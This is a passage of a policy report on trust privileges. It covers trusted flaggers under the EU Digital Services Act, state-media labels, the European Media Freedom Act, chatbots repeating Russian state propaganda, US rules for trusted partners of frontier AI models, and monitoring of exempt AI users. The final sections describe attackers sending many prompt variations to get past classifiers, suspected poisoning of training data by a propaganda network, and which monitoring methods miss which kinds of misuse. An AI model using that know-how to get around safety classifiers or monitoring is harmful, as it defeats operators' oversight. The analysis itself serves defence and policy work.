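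Platforms ran their own flagger programs long before the law required any. A study for the Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, which often chose members by reputation (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). YouTube's Priority Flagger program and Meta's Trusted Partner program both accept organisations with expertise in any policy area. YouTube reviews priority flaggers' reports first because it expects them to be accurate, but it applies its usual rules and doesn't remove videos automatically. Meta's partners also advise the company on local conditions. Neither program gives members a legal right to a quick answer.

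### False owners of 50,000 songs

Copyright owners have the most powerful reporting privilege on YouTube. They supply copies of their songs or videos to its Content ID system, which compares uploads with them. When the system finds a match, it takes the action the owner chose in advance, such as blocking the video or sending its advertising revenue to the owner. YouTube gives direct access only to owners of large catalogues, but smaller owners can go through an intermediary.

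Starting in 2017, two men in Arizona used an intermediary to claim more than 50,000 songs they did not own. They collected about $23 million in royalties over roughly four years. Both pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced one to 70 months in prison.

This was impersonation, and it worked because the software checked whether a video contained a song but not who owned the song. The real owners could have refuted the claims, but only after noticing that their money was going to someone else. A reporting privilege that pays its holder also attracts people who want money and have no interest in silencing anyone.

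Few uploaders dispute automatic copyright claims, even though many disputes succeed. Content ID made more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of those disputes. The undisputed claims were probably more accurate than the disputed ones, but some uploaders with a good case may not have known how to dispute a claim or may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

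### Police requests about drill music

In January 2022, an Instagram user posted a clip of "Secrets Not Safe" by the London rapper Chinx (OS). The track is drill, a style of rap whose lyrics often refer to violence between gangs. London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta and asked it to review all posts of the track, which they thought could provoke retaliation. Meta's specialists decided that the lyrics contained a veiled threat and removed 52 posts. Its software then removed the track another 112 times.

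The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision that November because it found too little evidence of a credible threat. It also criticised Meta for acting on police requests without requiring them to meet a minimum standard of justification. Meta had good reason to listen to the police, who may have known about local disputes that its staff couldn't have discovered, but it still needed enough evidence to judge the claim for itself.

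In response to a freedom of information request from the Board, the police said they had asked social networks and streaming services to review or remove music 992 times in the year to May 2022, and that the companies had removed content in 879 cases. (The force had first reported 286 requests and 255 removals.) Every request concerned drill. The Board examined only one clip, so it's unclear whether the other removals were also wrong. The 89% removal rate doesn't settle the question, because at least one company had accepted a request without good evidence.

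The police were not a designated flagger in this case, and British police fall outside the EU's system. Informal influence can apparently achieve as much as formal status, while leaving fewer records.

### Article 22 of the Digital Services Act

Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act now sets out a public procedure for choosing trusted flaggers. Organisations apply to their national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, they must show expertise in finding and reporting illegal content, independence from online platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective work. Trusted flagger status applies across the EU. Platforms must handle trusted flaggers' notices first and decide on them without undue delay. Platforms alone decide whether to remove anything, so the law grants flaggers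 priority but neither of the stronger privileges.

A trusted flagger's reports get priority only within its approved field. The *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, explains that a platform needn't prioritise a report of animal cruelty from a flagger approved for illegal speech. The limit also reduces what a thief can do with a stolen credential. For example, he can't use an anti-piracy group's credential to get priority for a false accusation of hate speech.

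Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, counts 90 designated flaggers in 22 member states as of 6 November 2026, up from just over 70 in May. The flaggers include child protection hotlines, fact-checkers, consumer groups and private anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, such as Ireland's central bank, which reports financial scams.

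Flaggers must publish annual reports that break down their notices by platform, type of content and the action the platform took. Under Article 22, a platform that receives many imprecise or poorly supported notices from a flagger must tell the regulator that approved the flagger. If the regulator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation. If the flagger no longer meets the conditions, the regulator must revoke its status after giving it a chance to respond.

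Revoking a flagger's status works only if platforms find out, as browser makers learned with web certificates. The Commission keeps a public database of flaggers, but BVDW (2026), which represents German digital companies, notes that nothing requires the Commission to tell platforms when a flagger loses its status. A platform that doesn't check the database could keep prioritizing reports from a suspended flagger.

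The Commission published its draft guidelines on 29 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year, but had not done so by 18 November. The guidelines will not be binding, but regulators and auditors will probably treat them as a standard. Under the draft, platforms should on average handle trusted flaggers' notices faster than other notices about the same kind of content. BVDW would prefer to use the median, since a few difficult cases can distort an average.

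The draft also covers the takeover of trusted flaggers' accounts. HateAid proves its status to TikTok and X through an account it created on each platform, so anyone who stole one of those accounts could send notices in HateAid's name. The draft suggests two-factor login and secure digital certificates. BVDW supports verification but wants each platform to choose its own method.

*Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft would have regulators scrutinise commercial applicants more closely. BVDW objects that the Act makes no such distinction, and would judge applicants by the quality of their notices. The Content ID fraud supports the Commission's position, because a company that profits from removals has a motive to overclaim. But a charity can also be careless, so regulators should measure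 the quality of everyone's notices.

The work that designation requires is hard for small organisations to fund. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven designated flaggers. One organisation spent more than 200 hours on an application that took six or seven months. The work brings no extra money, and some platforms make it slower. Meta accepts 20 links at a time, while another platform accepts ten through a form that expires after an hour. This favours organisations with wealthy members or government grants, and an organisation that depends on one funder is easier to capture.

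### What platforms did with the notices

Point de Contact, a French hotline and trusted flagger, sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and platforms removed 97% of the content, according to Better Internet for Kids. The removal rate was 99.88% for child protection material. INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, reports that the rate was only 64% for intimate images posted without consent.

REspect! im Netz's *Ergebnisse der Tätigkeit als Trusted Flagger im Jahr 2025* (2026) describes 1,576 notices, mostly about banned symbols and incitement to hatred. Platforms removed or restricted 80% of the posts, but the rate varied widely by platform.

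| Platform | Notices from REspect! in 2025 | Removed or restricted in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| X | 671 | 73% |
| Facebook | 550 | 84% |
| TikTok | 163 | 94% |
| Instagram | 112 | 91% |
| YouTube | 34 | 97% |
| Telegram | 15 | 0% (no replies) |
| Reddit | 7 | 0% (all rejected) |

X usually replied within an hour, faster than the other platforms, but rejected more than a quarter of the notices REspect! sent. Meta took between a day and two weeks. REspect! used the same procedure for every platform, so much of this variation probably comes from the platforms themselves, although each may also have received a different mix of content.

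HateAid sent 420 notices between June and December, and platforms removed 65% of the content. When a platform reached a decision, it agreed with HateAid about 91% of the time. The two rates differ mainly because some notices received no decision, and most of those went to pornography sites. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations' *Trusted flagger* (2026) reports that platforms deleted about half of the content the federation flagged, which included fake shops and unsafe products, and that some platforms replied late or not at all.

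Trusted flaggers find material that platforms have missed, and when platforms reply to their notices, they usually agree. This is reasonable evidence that giving these notices priority is useful. The evidence would be stronger if flaggers could show that platforms decide on their notices faster than on ordinary ones. The flaggers whom Sekwenz and colleagues brought together couldn't agree on how to measure this, partly because some platforms don't confirm when a notice arrived.

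### Suspected and documented abuse

EFF and ARTICLE 19 warn of misuse, as does the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, but neither submission cites a case in which a designated flagger knowingly sent false notices or lost its status. The documented abuses on YouTube and the questionable removals in London involved other reporting channels.

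However, outsiders would find it hard to detect abuse by designated flaggers. Platforms must record the posts they remove in a public database, but one flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that perhaps fewer than ten of its dozens of notices appeared there. Platforms may be recording many removals prompted by flaggers as violations of their own rules. They gave that reason for 203 of the 271 posts they removed after HateAid's notices. A researcher looking for wrongful removals that began with a flagger would miss such cases.

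### State influence over flaggers

REspect!, run by a youth foundation, became Germany's first designated trusted flagger in October 2024. Announcing the designation, the head of the regulator said platforms could now quickly remove illegal content, hate and fake news. Critics saw this as state censorship, since hateful or false statements are often legal.

REspect!'s procedure is narrower than that announcement suggested. The public reported 21,813 cases to it in 2025, and its lawyers sent the 4,677 they considered potentially criminal to the federal police. REspect! contacted a platform only if the police agreed and the post was still online, so it sent 1,576 notices. The police check protects legal speech, but it also involves the state. Public money makes up 90% of REspect!'s funding, and the Act requires flaggers to be independent only of platforms. Under the draft guidelines, regulators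 would also check for political influence.

The critics' concern is strongest for the 87 notices about insulting or defaming politicians, which is a specific offense under German law. Platforms removed only about half of the posts reported in these notices, compared with more than 80% of those reported for banned symbols or incitement to hatred. Either REspect! and the police judged insults too strictly or the platforms were too lenient, but the figures don't show which.

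In December 2025, the US government barred HateAid's two managing directors, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, from entering the country. It accused them and three other Europeans of pressing American platforms to censor American views. HateAid called the ban an act of repression.

Both sides can find support in HateAid's figures. About half of its notices concerned insults, which are a crime in Germany but mostly protected speech in the United States. Most of the resulting removals applied worldwide, so complaints under German law often affected what Americans could see. But the platforms removed those posts worldwide because the posts broke the platforms' own rules. When they found that a post broke only German law, they blocked it only in Germany. Most of HateAid's notices came from its work with victims, including women whose former partners had published intimate images of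 them.

A flagger with government powers raises a more serious problem. In October 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor public posts and apply for flagger status. The Commission says this would help against smugglers who organise border crossings on social media, and the Act's preamble names Europol, the EU's police agency, as a possible flagger. But Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals or demand information about users, and its monitoring would cover disinformation, which may be legal.

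The European Commission's draft guidelines advise against giving trusted flagger status to authorities that can order removals. Frontex would only request such orders, so the Commission's plan to give it this status may comply with the wording. But a platform that received a notice from Frontex would know that an order might follow if it refused. *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (Gullo, 2026) explains why the Electronic Frontier Foundation and 27 other organisations want the Commission to withdraw the plan.

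The critics have the better argument. An authority that believes a post is illegal can already seek a formal order, which comes with legal safeguards. If someone's life is in danger, a platform should act quickly no matter who reports the danger.

### Scoring a flagger on blind review

To measure a flagger's accuracy, a platform needs reviewers who don't know which notices came from that flagger. Suppose a flagger sends 10,000 notices in a year and the platform removes 98% of the posts. The platform picks 200 of the notices at random, deletes the flagger's name, and mixes them with ordinary reports and posts that nobody reported, so that reviewers don't assume every post is illegal. New reviewers uphold 160 of the 200, or 80%, compared with the original 98%.

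With a sample of this size, the true share of correct notices is probably between 74% and 85%. If it is 80%, about 8,000 of the notices were correct, and at least 1,800 of the platform's 9,800 removals were wrong.

The removal rate was misleading because the original reviewers had deferred to the flagger. Suppose they accept its word on a share *d* of notices and judge the rest correctly. If a share *a* of its notices are correct, then

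> removal rate = d + (1 − d) × a

If reviewers defer on 90% of notices, a flagger that is right 80% of the time gets a removal rate of 98%, and one that is right only 40% of the time still gets 94%. If removal is automatic, the deferral rate *d* is 100%, and even a flagger that chose posts at random would have a removal rate of 100%. Removals made on a flagger's word reflect the platform's existing trust in it, so they aren't evidence that the trust is justified.

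A flagger's score in blind review can help a platform decide what privilege the flagger deserves. At 80% accuracy, a flagger sends four correct notices for every wrong one. By the earlier rule for blocking, automatic removal is then worthwhile only if removing a legitimate post does less than four times as much damage as leaving an illegal one up until someone reviews it. If blind review confirmed an accuracy of 99.88% for child protection material, the ratio would be more than 800 to one, which would easily justify hiding such posts at once and reviewing them afterwards.

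An overall score can still hide targeted abuse. Suppose a captured flagger sends 950 correct notices about scams and 50 false ones about a minister's critics. It scores 95%, and a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten of the false notices. A platform should therefore score a flagger separately on each kind of content and check more of the notices about journalists, activists and political opponents. This is feasible because designated flaggers send so few notices that a platform could review all 420 from a flagger the size of HateAid.

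The Global Network Initiative wants platforms to publish how many flaggers' notices they accept and reject, with separate figures for government-affiliated flaggers. It also wants those flaggers to reapply every two years and meet minimum standards, because their status otherwise doesn't expire. Both proposals would help regulators notice a flagger that has changed since its approval. But acceptance rates would have the same flaw as removal rates unless some reviews were blind.

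Blind reviewers make mistakes too, especially about insults and satire, where lawyers may disagree. Two reviewers could judge each of these posts separately, and a specialist in the relevant country's law could decide when they differ. If the reviewers often differ, the platform should not penalise the flagger for every rejected notice, but it should not remove such posts automatically either.

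## Treating state media and governments as sources

Identity checks help least when a source is genuine but a government controls what it reports. Suppose a platform gives established news organisations a second review before it removes their posts, and a national broadcaster applies. The broadcaster has a licence, 2,000 employees, sixty years of archives and well-protected accounts. If a minister decides what it reports about a war, the exemption protects the minister's claims, even though nobody has forged or stolen anything. The platform needs to know who controls the newsroom, which passports and company registers don't show.

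Control can also change while the institution stays the same. Poland's public broadcaster, TVP, kept its name and channels when the Law and Justice government took over its management in 2016, and again when the next government replaced that management in December 2023. A platform that vetted TVP in 2015 would have had to notice both changes itself.

A good overall record can hide targeted falsehoods, as it can with a captured flagger. Suppose a state-controlled outlet publishes 1,000 articles a month, 20 of them about a war its government is fighting. If 15 of those 20 are false and everything else is true, the outlet is 98.5% accurate overall but only 25% accurate on the war. An exemption based on the overall figure would loosen checks on the war coverage, which needs them most.

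### How platforms judged independence

A newsroom has editorial independence if its own editors decide what to publish and the government cannot dictate the coverage or punish them for it. Outsiders rarely see government pressure directly, such as a minister's phone call to an editor, so platforms have relied on observable signs such as funding, ownership, appointments and legal protections.

YouTube began labelling broadcasters in 2018 according to whether they received government or public money. Funding is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish Russia's RT from Britain's BBC, since both receive public money. In 2020 Facebook based its labels on editorial control, which it judged by ownership, governance and newsroom leadership as well as funding. An outlet could appeal by pointing to a law that protected its independence and an outside assessment that the protection worked. Facebook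 was right to ask for both, since a government can ignore its own broadcasting law.

Twitter announced a similar test in August 2020. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Twitter to label accounts of government officials and state-linked media*, the label applied to outlets where a state controlled editorial content through money, political pressure, or control over production and distribution. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2020) reports that Twitter started with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and also labelled the outlets' senior staff. Twitter's policy named the BBC and the US network NPR as examples of state-financed media that would not get the label because they were editorially independent.

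Twitter also stopped recommending posts from labelled accounts, as Turvill (2020) reported in *Twitter labels ‘state-affiliated’ news outlets and journalists*, so those accounts lost reach. This was the reverse of a source exemption, because Twitter treated an outlet's posts more strictly whatever their content. An independent broadcaster labelled by mistake could therefore lose part of its audience.

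### The NPR dispute

On 4 April 2023, Twitter labelled NPR "US state-affiliated media". NPR's chief executive pointed out that Twitter's guidelines exempted NPR by name, and Twitter then deleted that passage, according to Engadget's *Twitter removes 'US state-affiliated media' label from NPR account*. *Twitter just designated NPR as ‘state-affiliated media’* (Bove, 2023) reports that Elon Musk had approved the deletion.

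According to Michigan Public (2023), the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money, supplied under 1% of NPR's $300 million yearly budget, and the government did not tell NPR what to publish. NPR's indirect public funding was larger. It also collected dues from local stations, which received some of their money from public institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Neither kind of funding shows that a government controlled NPR's reporting. According to Brookings, Senator Ron Wyden called the label an insult to press freedom, while Republicans who wanted to end NPR's funding welcomed it.

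Four days later Twitter changed the label to "Government-funded Media" and also gave it to the BBC and Voice of America (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk changes NPR's Twitter label to 'Government-funded Media'*). The new wording was more accurate but gave readers less information about government control. Twitter also applied its labels unevenly. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that public broadcasters in Canada and Australia had no such label at the time, and that Twitter had earlier removed the state-affiliated label from an Abu Dhabi newspaper without explanation.

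NPR and several other broadcasters stopped posting. On 20 April Twitter dropped all of these labels, including those on RT, Sputnik and China's Xinhua, according to TheWrap's *Twitter Drops ‘Government-Funded’ Label From NPR, PBS After News Orgs Quit Platform*. Its page explaining the policy also disappeared. Twitter's 2020 test was defensible, but no outside body could stop the company's owner from rewriting it to fit a particular outlet.

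### Engagement after the labels went

NewsGuard counted likes and reposts for 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media accounts in the 90 days before and after the change. The total rose 70%, from 2.93 million to 4.98 million, according to The Hill's *Russia, China, Iran state media see boost on X*.

Removing the labels may not have caused all of that rise. The comparison had no control group of similar accounts that were never labelled, and the second period included the mutiny of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, which would have drawn readers to Russian outlets anyway. Twitter had also limited the reach of labelled accounts, and lifting those limits could raise engagement even if no reader noticed the labels. Likes and reposts also don't measure whether anyone believed the posts.

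Experiments can isolate a label's effect. In 2020 Nassetta and Gross showed people election misinformation from RT with and without a label naming RT's state connection. The label reduced the misinformation's effect, but only when it was too prominent to miss. Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski later estimated that Facebook's labels cut sharing of state-controlled outlets' posts by 34% and likes by 46%. Labels therefore probably reduce the influence of state media, but how much depends on how visible they are, and NewsGuard's 70% is a poor estimate of the reduction.

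### Cloned newspapers

A government can imitate a trusted newspaper that it doesn't control. In 2022 the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed a Russian campaign, called Doppelganger, that had cloned the websites of at least 17 media organisations, including the Guardian, Germany's Bild and the Italian news agency ANSA. The clones had similar web addresses, used the real logos and layouts, and carried invented articles hostile to Ukraine. Meta traced the campaign to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency. The US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's web addresses in September 2024.

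This was impersonation, so identity checks do work against it. A platform that gives lighter checks to links from the Guardian should tie the exemption to the paper's exact web address, because a classifier that recognises a newspaper by its name and design would exempt the clone. Checking for a valid web certificate would not help, since a clone's operators control its address and can legitimately get a certificate for it. Readers are harder to protect, because many look at the logo, not the address. Blocking individual addresses is also slow when the operators keep registering new ones.

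### Europe's media privilege

The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) gives media organisations a legal right to special treatment on very large platforms. Article 18, in force since August 2025, covers removals and restrictions based on a platform's own rules. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026), the platform must notify the outlet, explain its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply before such a removal takes effect. This requirement does not apply to illegal content, the protection of children or measures against the systemic risks named in the Digital Services Act.

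To qualify, an outlet must declare that it is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties, other countries, and bodies that other countries control or finance. It must also declare that it discloses its ownership, answers to a media regulator or follows a recognised system of self-regulation such as a press council, and keeps AI-generated content under human review.

The declaration is a list of checkboxes. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) recommend an electronic signature and a test to keep out bots, but a state broadcaster can easily have a person tick the boxes. Outlets may attach evidence of their independence, such as internal rules that protect editors, but a platform should not reject a declaration for lacking such evidence.

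A platform can still reject a false declaration or cancel one it has accepted. It can look the outlet up in public databases of media ownership, and regulators, press councils and fact-checkers can report problems. If a fact-checker reports one, the platform should ask the relevant regulator or press council to confirm it. A platform that rejects or cancels a declaration must give the outlet its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. It can't reject an outlet merely for breaking the platform's content rules. This prevents platforms from removing protection from outlets they dislike, but it also means that an outlet that repeatedly breaks the rules keeps its right to 24 hours' notice.

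The procedure is weakest at establishing independence. Under the act, platforms must consult a regulator when they reasonably doubt that an outlet is subject to regulation or self-regulation. The regulator can check its register, but an entry there doesn't show that the outlet is free from government interference. Where a government controls both the broadcaster and the regulator, the regulator's confirmation is very weak evidence of independence.

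Publishing the declarations should help, because a journalist in the outlet's own country could spot a false one. The European Commission wants platforms to publish them in machine-readable form. As with the logs of web certificates, this only helps if somebody checks them. EU sanctions, which had already banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in 2022, cover the most notorious cases separately.

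Supporters include the EU's board of national media regulators, which called the guidelines an important step for protecting editorial content that meets professional standards (Media Board, 2026). Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, expects fewer mistaken removals of legitimate news (*Article 18 ‘Media privilege’*). That benefit is real, because a classifier can misclassify a report from a war zone as the violence it describes.

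EU DisinfoLab and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed special treatment for media while legislators were drafting the act. Critics of such exemptions fear that propagandists will claim them, or that platforms will end up deciding who counts as a journalist. Stricter checks on declarations would make false claims harder but give platforms more power to make that decision.

Like Meta's cross-check delay, the notice period leaves the post visible in the meantime. If the post gets half its views on the first day, half its audience will see it before the platform can act. Outside the exceptions, this delay does serious harm when the post is a fabricated atrocity story, but little when it prevents the mistaken removal of an election report. A shorter notice period for outlets with several recent, confirmed violations would reduce the harm without ending their protection.

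### Exemptions for politicians

Platforms have given politicians exemptions because of their office, without claiming that they are neutral. From 2019, Twitter could leave up a rule-breaking post by a verified official with more than 100,000 followers if seeing it was in the public interest. Twitter put the post behind a notice and stopped promoting it. Facebook announced the same year that it would treat politicians' speech as newsworthy by default, but dropped that presumption in 2021.

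Voters have an unusually strong interest in what their leaders say, even when it is false or offensive. But a president's call to violence is more likely to lead to violence than a stranger's. High office makes both wrong blocks and misses more harmful, so it can't by itself justify a higher threshold for blocking. Twitter's compromise kept posts available but reduced their audience, which suits insults and lies better than direct threats.

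### What chatbots do with state media

A chatbot that searches the web chooses sources for the user, and it may cite a state outlet and an independent newspaper with the same small link. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited sources that the institute attributed to the Russian state.

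Neutral questions produced such citations 11% of the time, and requests to support a false claim produced them 24% of the time. OpenAI objected that the test measured search results, which ChatGPT clearly labels as such, and not what its models produce on their own. That describes the mechanism fairly but does little to help a user who reads the answer. A better objection is that a citation isn't an endorsement. Someone who asks what the Russian government wants from peace talks should probably see what Russian state media report, clearly labeled.

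In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested whether ten chatbots would repeat false claims from the Pravda network. The network is about 150 websites, unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers, so NewsGuard suspected that the articles were meant for software that collects text for AI systems. NewsGuard put 15 of the false claims to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the claim, and just under half debunked it. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

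Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates later that year, in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its prompts. The references appeared mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had written little about, which suggests that the chatbots used Pravda sites because they found few other sources, not because anyone had successfully manipulated the models.

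The two studies used different claims, prompts and chatbots, so neither rate describes ordinary use. NewsGuard's rate of one third is closer to what a motivated user could obtain in early 2025, and developers have replaced most of the models since then. The explanations have different remedies. If the network has contaminated the training data, developers need to remove its articles. If the problem is missing coverage, a chatbot should say it found no reliable source instead of relying on the only source available.

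On either account, a chatbot should count 150 sites that copy the same story as a single source. Otherwise, a government can make many sources seem to agree just by buying web addresses.

### The US government as an issuer

Governments also help decide which other organisations to trust. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave US agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both defends US systems and spies on foreign ones, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation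 and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, also says that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

Events that month made the description "voluntary" harder to believe. The table draws on Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

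| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could then use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those who work for US companies | Nobody, once Anthropic suspended both models the next day |
| 26 June | The government allows a limited release of Mythos 5 | Selected US companies and agencies |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | A small group of trusted partners |
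| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions | The public worldwide for Fable 5 from 1 July; a wider group for Mythos 5, still under discussion |
| 8 July | The government reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for broad release | The public, once OpenAI launched it |

Accounts differ on how far officials chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. In July, CNBC reported that future releases would need explicit government approval of each partner (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Its sources were anonymous, and a White House official replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." The June restrictions make that reply hard to accept in full. But CNBC also suggested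 that company-run programs might not survive, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still taking applications for theirs that autumn.

### The case for a government role

A model that finds flaws quickly is most useful to defenders if they get it before attackers do. Early access lets the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids fix their systems first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review period may also reveal potential for abuse sooner. DW reports that the administration cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse the models.

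Intelligence agencies may also know things a company can't find out. An applicant for Red Team Access might have real offices, certified testers and satisfied clients, and still be a front for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's ordinary evidence would not reveal that, but a classified file might.

This is probably why Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier, Specialized Access, together with the US government. Anthropic doesn't say whether the government can veto an applicant or what it checks. Government red teams may apply to Anthropic's program too, so US officials could influence decisions about both their own colleagues and another country's testers. For attacks on power grids and interbank transfers, a second opinion from people with access to intelligence seems worth that awkwardness. It would be harder to justify for the lower tiers, where the work is less dangerous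 and there are far more applicants.

### The fear of favouritism

According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 13 October. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies that are eager to become trusted partners but do not know how membership works.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. It also imagines them holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank names no actual partner chosen for political reasons. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's decision to call it a "supply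 chain risk". When the June restrictions ended, the commerce secretary wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune (2026)). That could mean better protection against hackers or something more political, and outsiders can't check which.

The White House's review framework could favour large developers without anyone intending it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly commented on a draft, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Smaller developers have fewer staff to deal with a classified process. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the document published. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the government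 may ask trusted partners for sensitive information and continuing cooperation, which gives it some influence over them.

Allies have a different complaint, about lost access. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days. When a US partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, the fix protects everyone who installs the update, so foreign defenders get some benefit from a purely American list, but not for systems that only they use, such as a national tax office's own software.

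Some of the president's supporters object to the restrictions themselves. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that limiting access would undercut the strategy of winning a global race through innovation (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). His argument grew stronger in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. A list of trusted partners can delay attackers only until they get a comparable model, and the framework reportedly excludes open models.

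The NSA's role gives it a conflict of interest under any president. Its engineers look for flaws to exploit in foreign systems, and Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic staff help the agency use Mythos for that purpose. A partner who finds and fixes such a flaw may end an operation that depends on it. The NSA should therefore not be the only one to decide who gets the best tools for finding flaws.

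Much of the secrecy is unnecessary. Publishing the hacking test could help attackers, but publishing the conditions for becoming a trusted partner would reveal no exploit, and Anthropic already publishes its own. In August five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation that included how a developer could appeal, with a classified annex if necessary. The government could also publish how many organisations of each kind applied and how many it accepted, without naming them. The order gives rejected applicants no right they can enforce in court, so unless Congress creates one, an applicant that suspects favouritism can complain only to the officials who rejected it.

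## Monitoring exempt users and withdrawing exemptions

A company or government that vets an applicant can judge only the applicant's circumstances at the time. Later changes show up only in how the holder uses the exemption. An operator can keep monitoring that use even where it has stopped blocking anything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, also puts monitoring and enforcement in separate categories. A tester with Anthropic's Red Team Access can get an exploit immediately, and the company can still examine the session an hour later. This review won't undo any harm from that exploit, but it may prevent the tester from getting another.

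### Ways to watch

All monitoring depends on logging. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, for example, can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and the company normally keeps them for up to 30 days. For an exempt account, the log should also record the user, the device, the tier, and whether the ordinary classifier would have blocked the request.

Offline classification runs a classifier over stored sessions after users have received their answers. Because nobody is waiting, the classifier can be slower and more thorough, and it can examine many sessions together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. A classifier that sees only one variation may mistake it for clumsy wording, but it can recognize the attack when it examines 200 sent in the same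 afternoon.

In random human review, people read a sample of sessions whether or not software has flagged them. This can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody has trained a classifier to find.

An operator can also compare what a holder does with what it said it would do. A firm that Anthropic has approved only for internal work may be breaking its terms if it asks about forty other companies' networks. But it may also be doing bug bounty research, which the terms allow. A list of authorised targets for each project would settle more of these cases.

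Alerts on changed behaviour compare an account's current activity with its past activity. They might flag a new country, a new kind of target, or work at hours when the holder has never worked before.

| Method | Most useful against | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline classification | Impostors, thieves and insiders whose requests form a harmful pattern | Capture, and misuse that looks like the holder's normal work |
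| Random human review | All four routes, if reviewers can recognise the harm | Anyone who misuses the exemption only a few times |
| Comparison with the declared purpose | Impersonation, insider misuse and capture | A thief or insider who stays within the declared kind of work |
| Alerts on changed behaviour | Takeover, and any misuse that starts suddenly | Impostors, who have no honest past to compare with, and gradual capture |

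Counting requests is a poor way to find the most dangerous users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The operators of one espionage campaign scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The espionage operators stood out because they had built software that let the model carry out most of an attack by itself.

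The best single marker was lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that used the model for this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The marker would be less useful in a tier for penetration testers, because clients pay them to do this. Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts, so we can't tell from their data how many honest testers an alert for lateral movement would flag.

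### What a random sample can show

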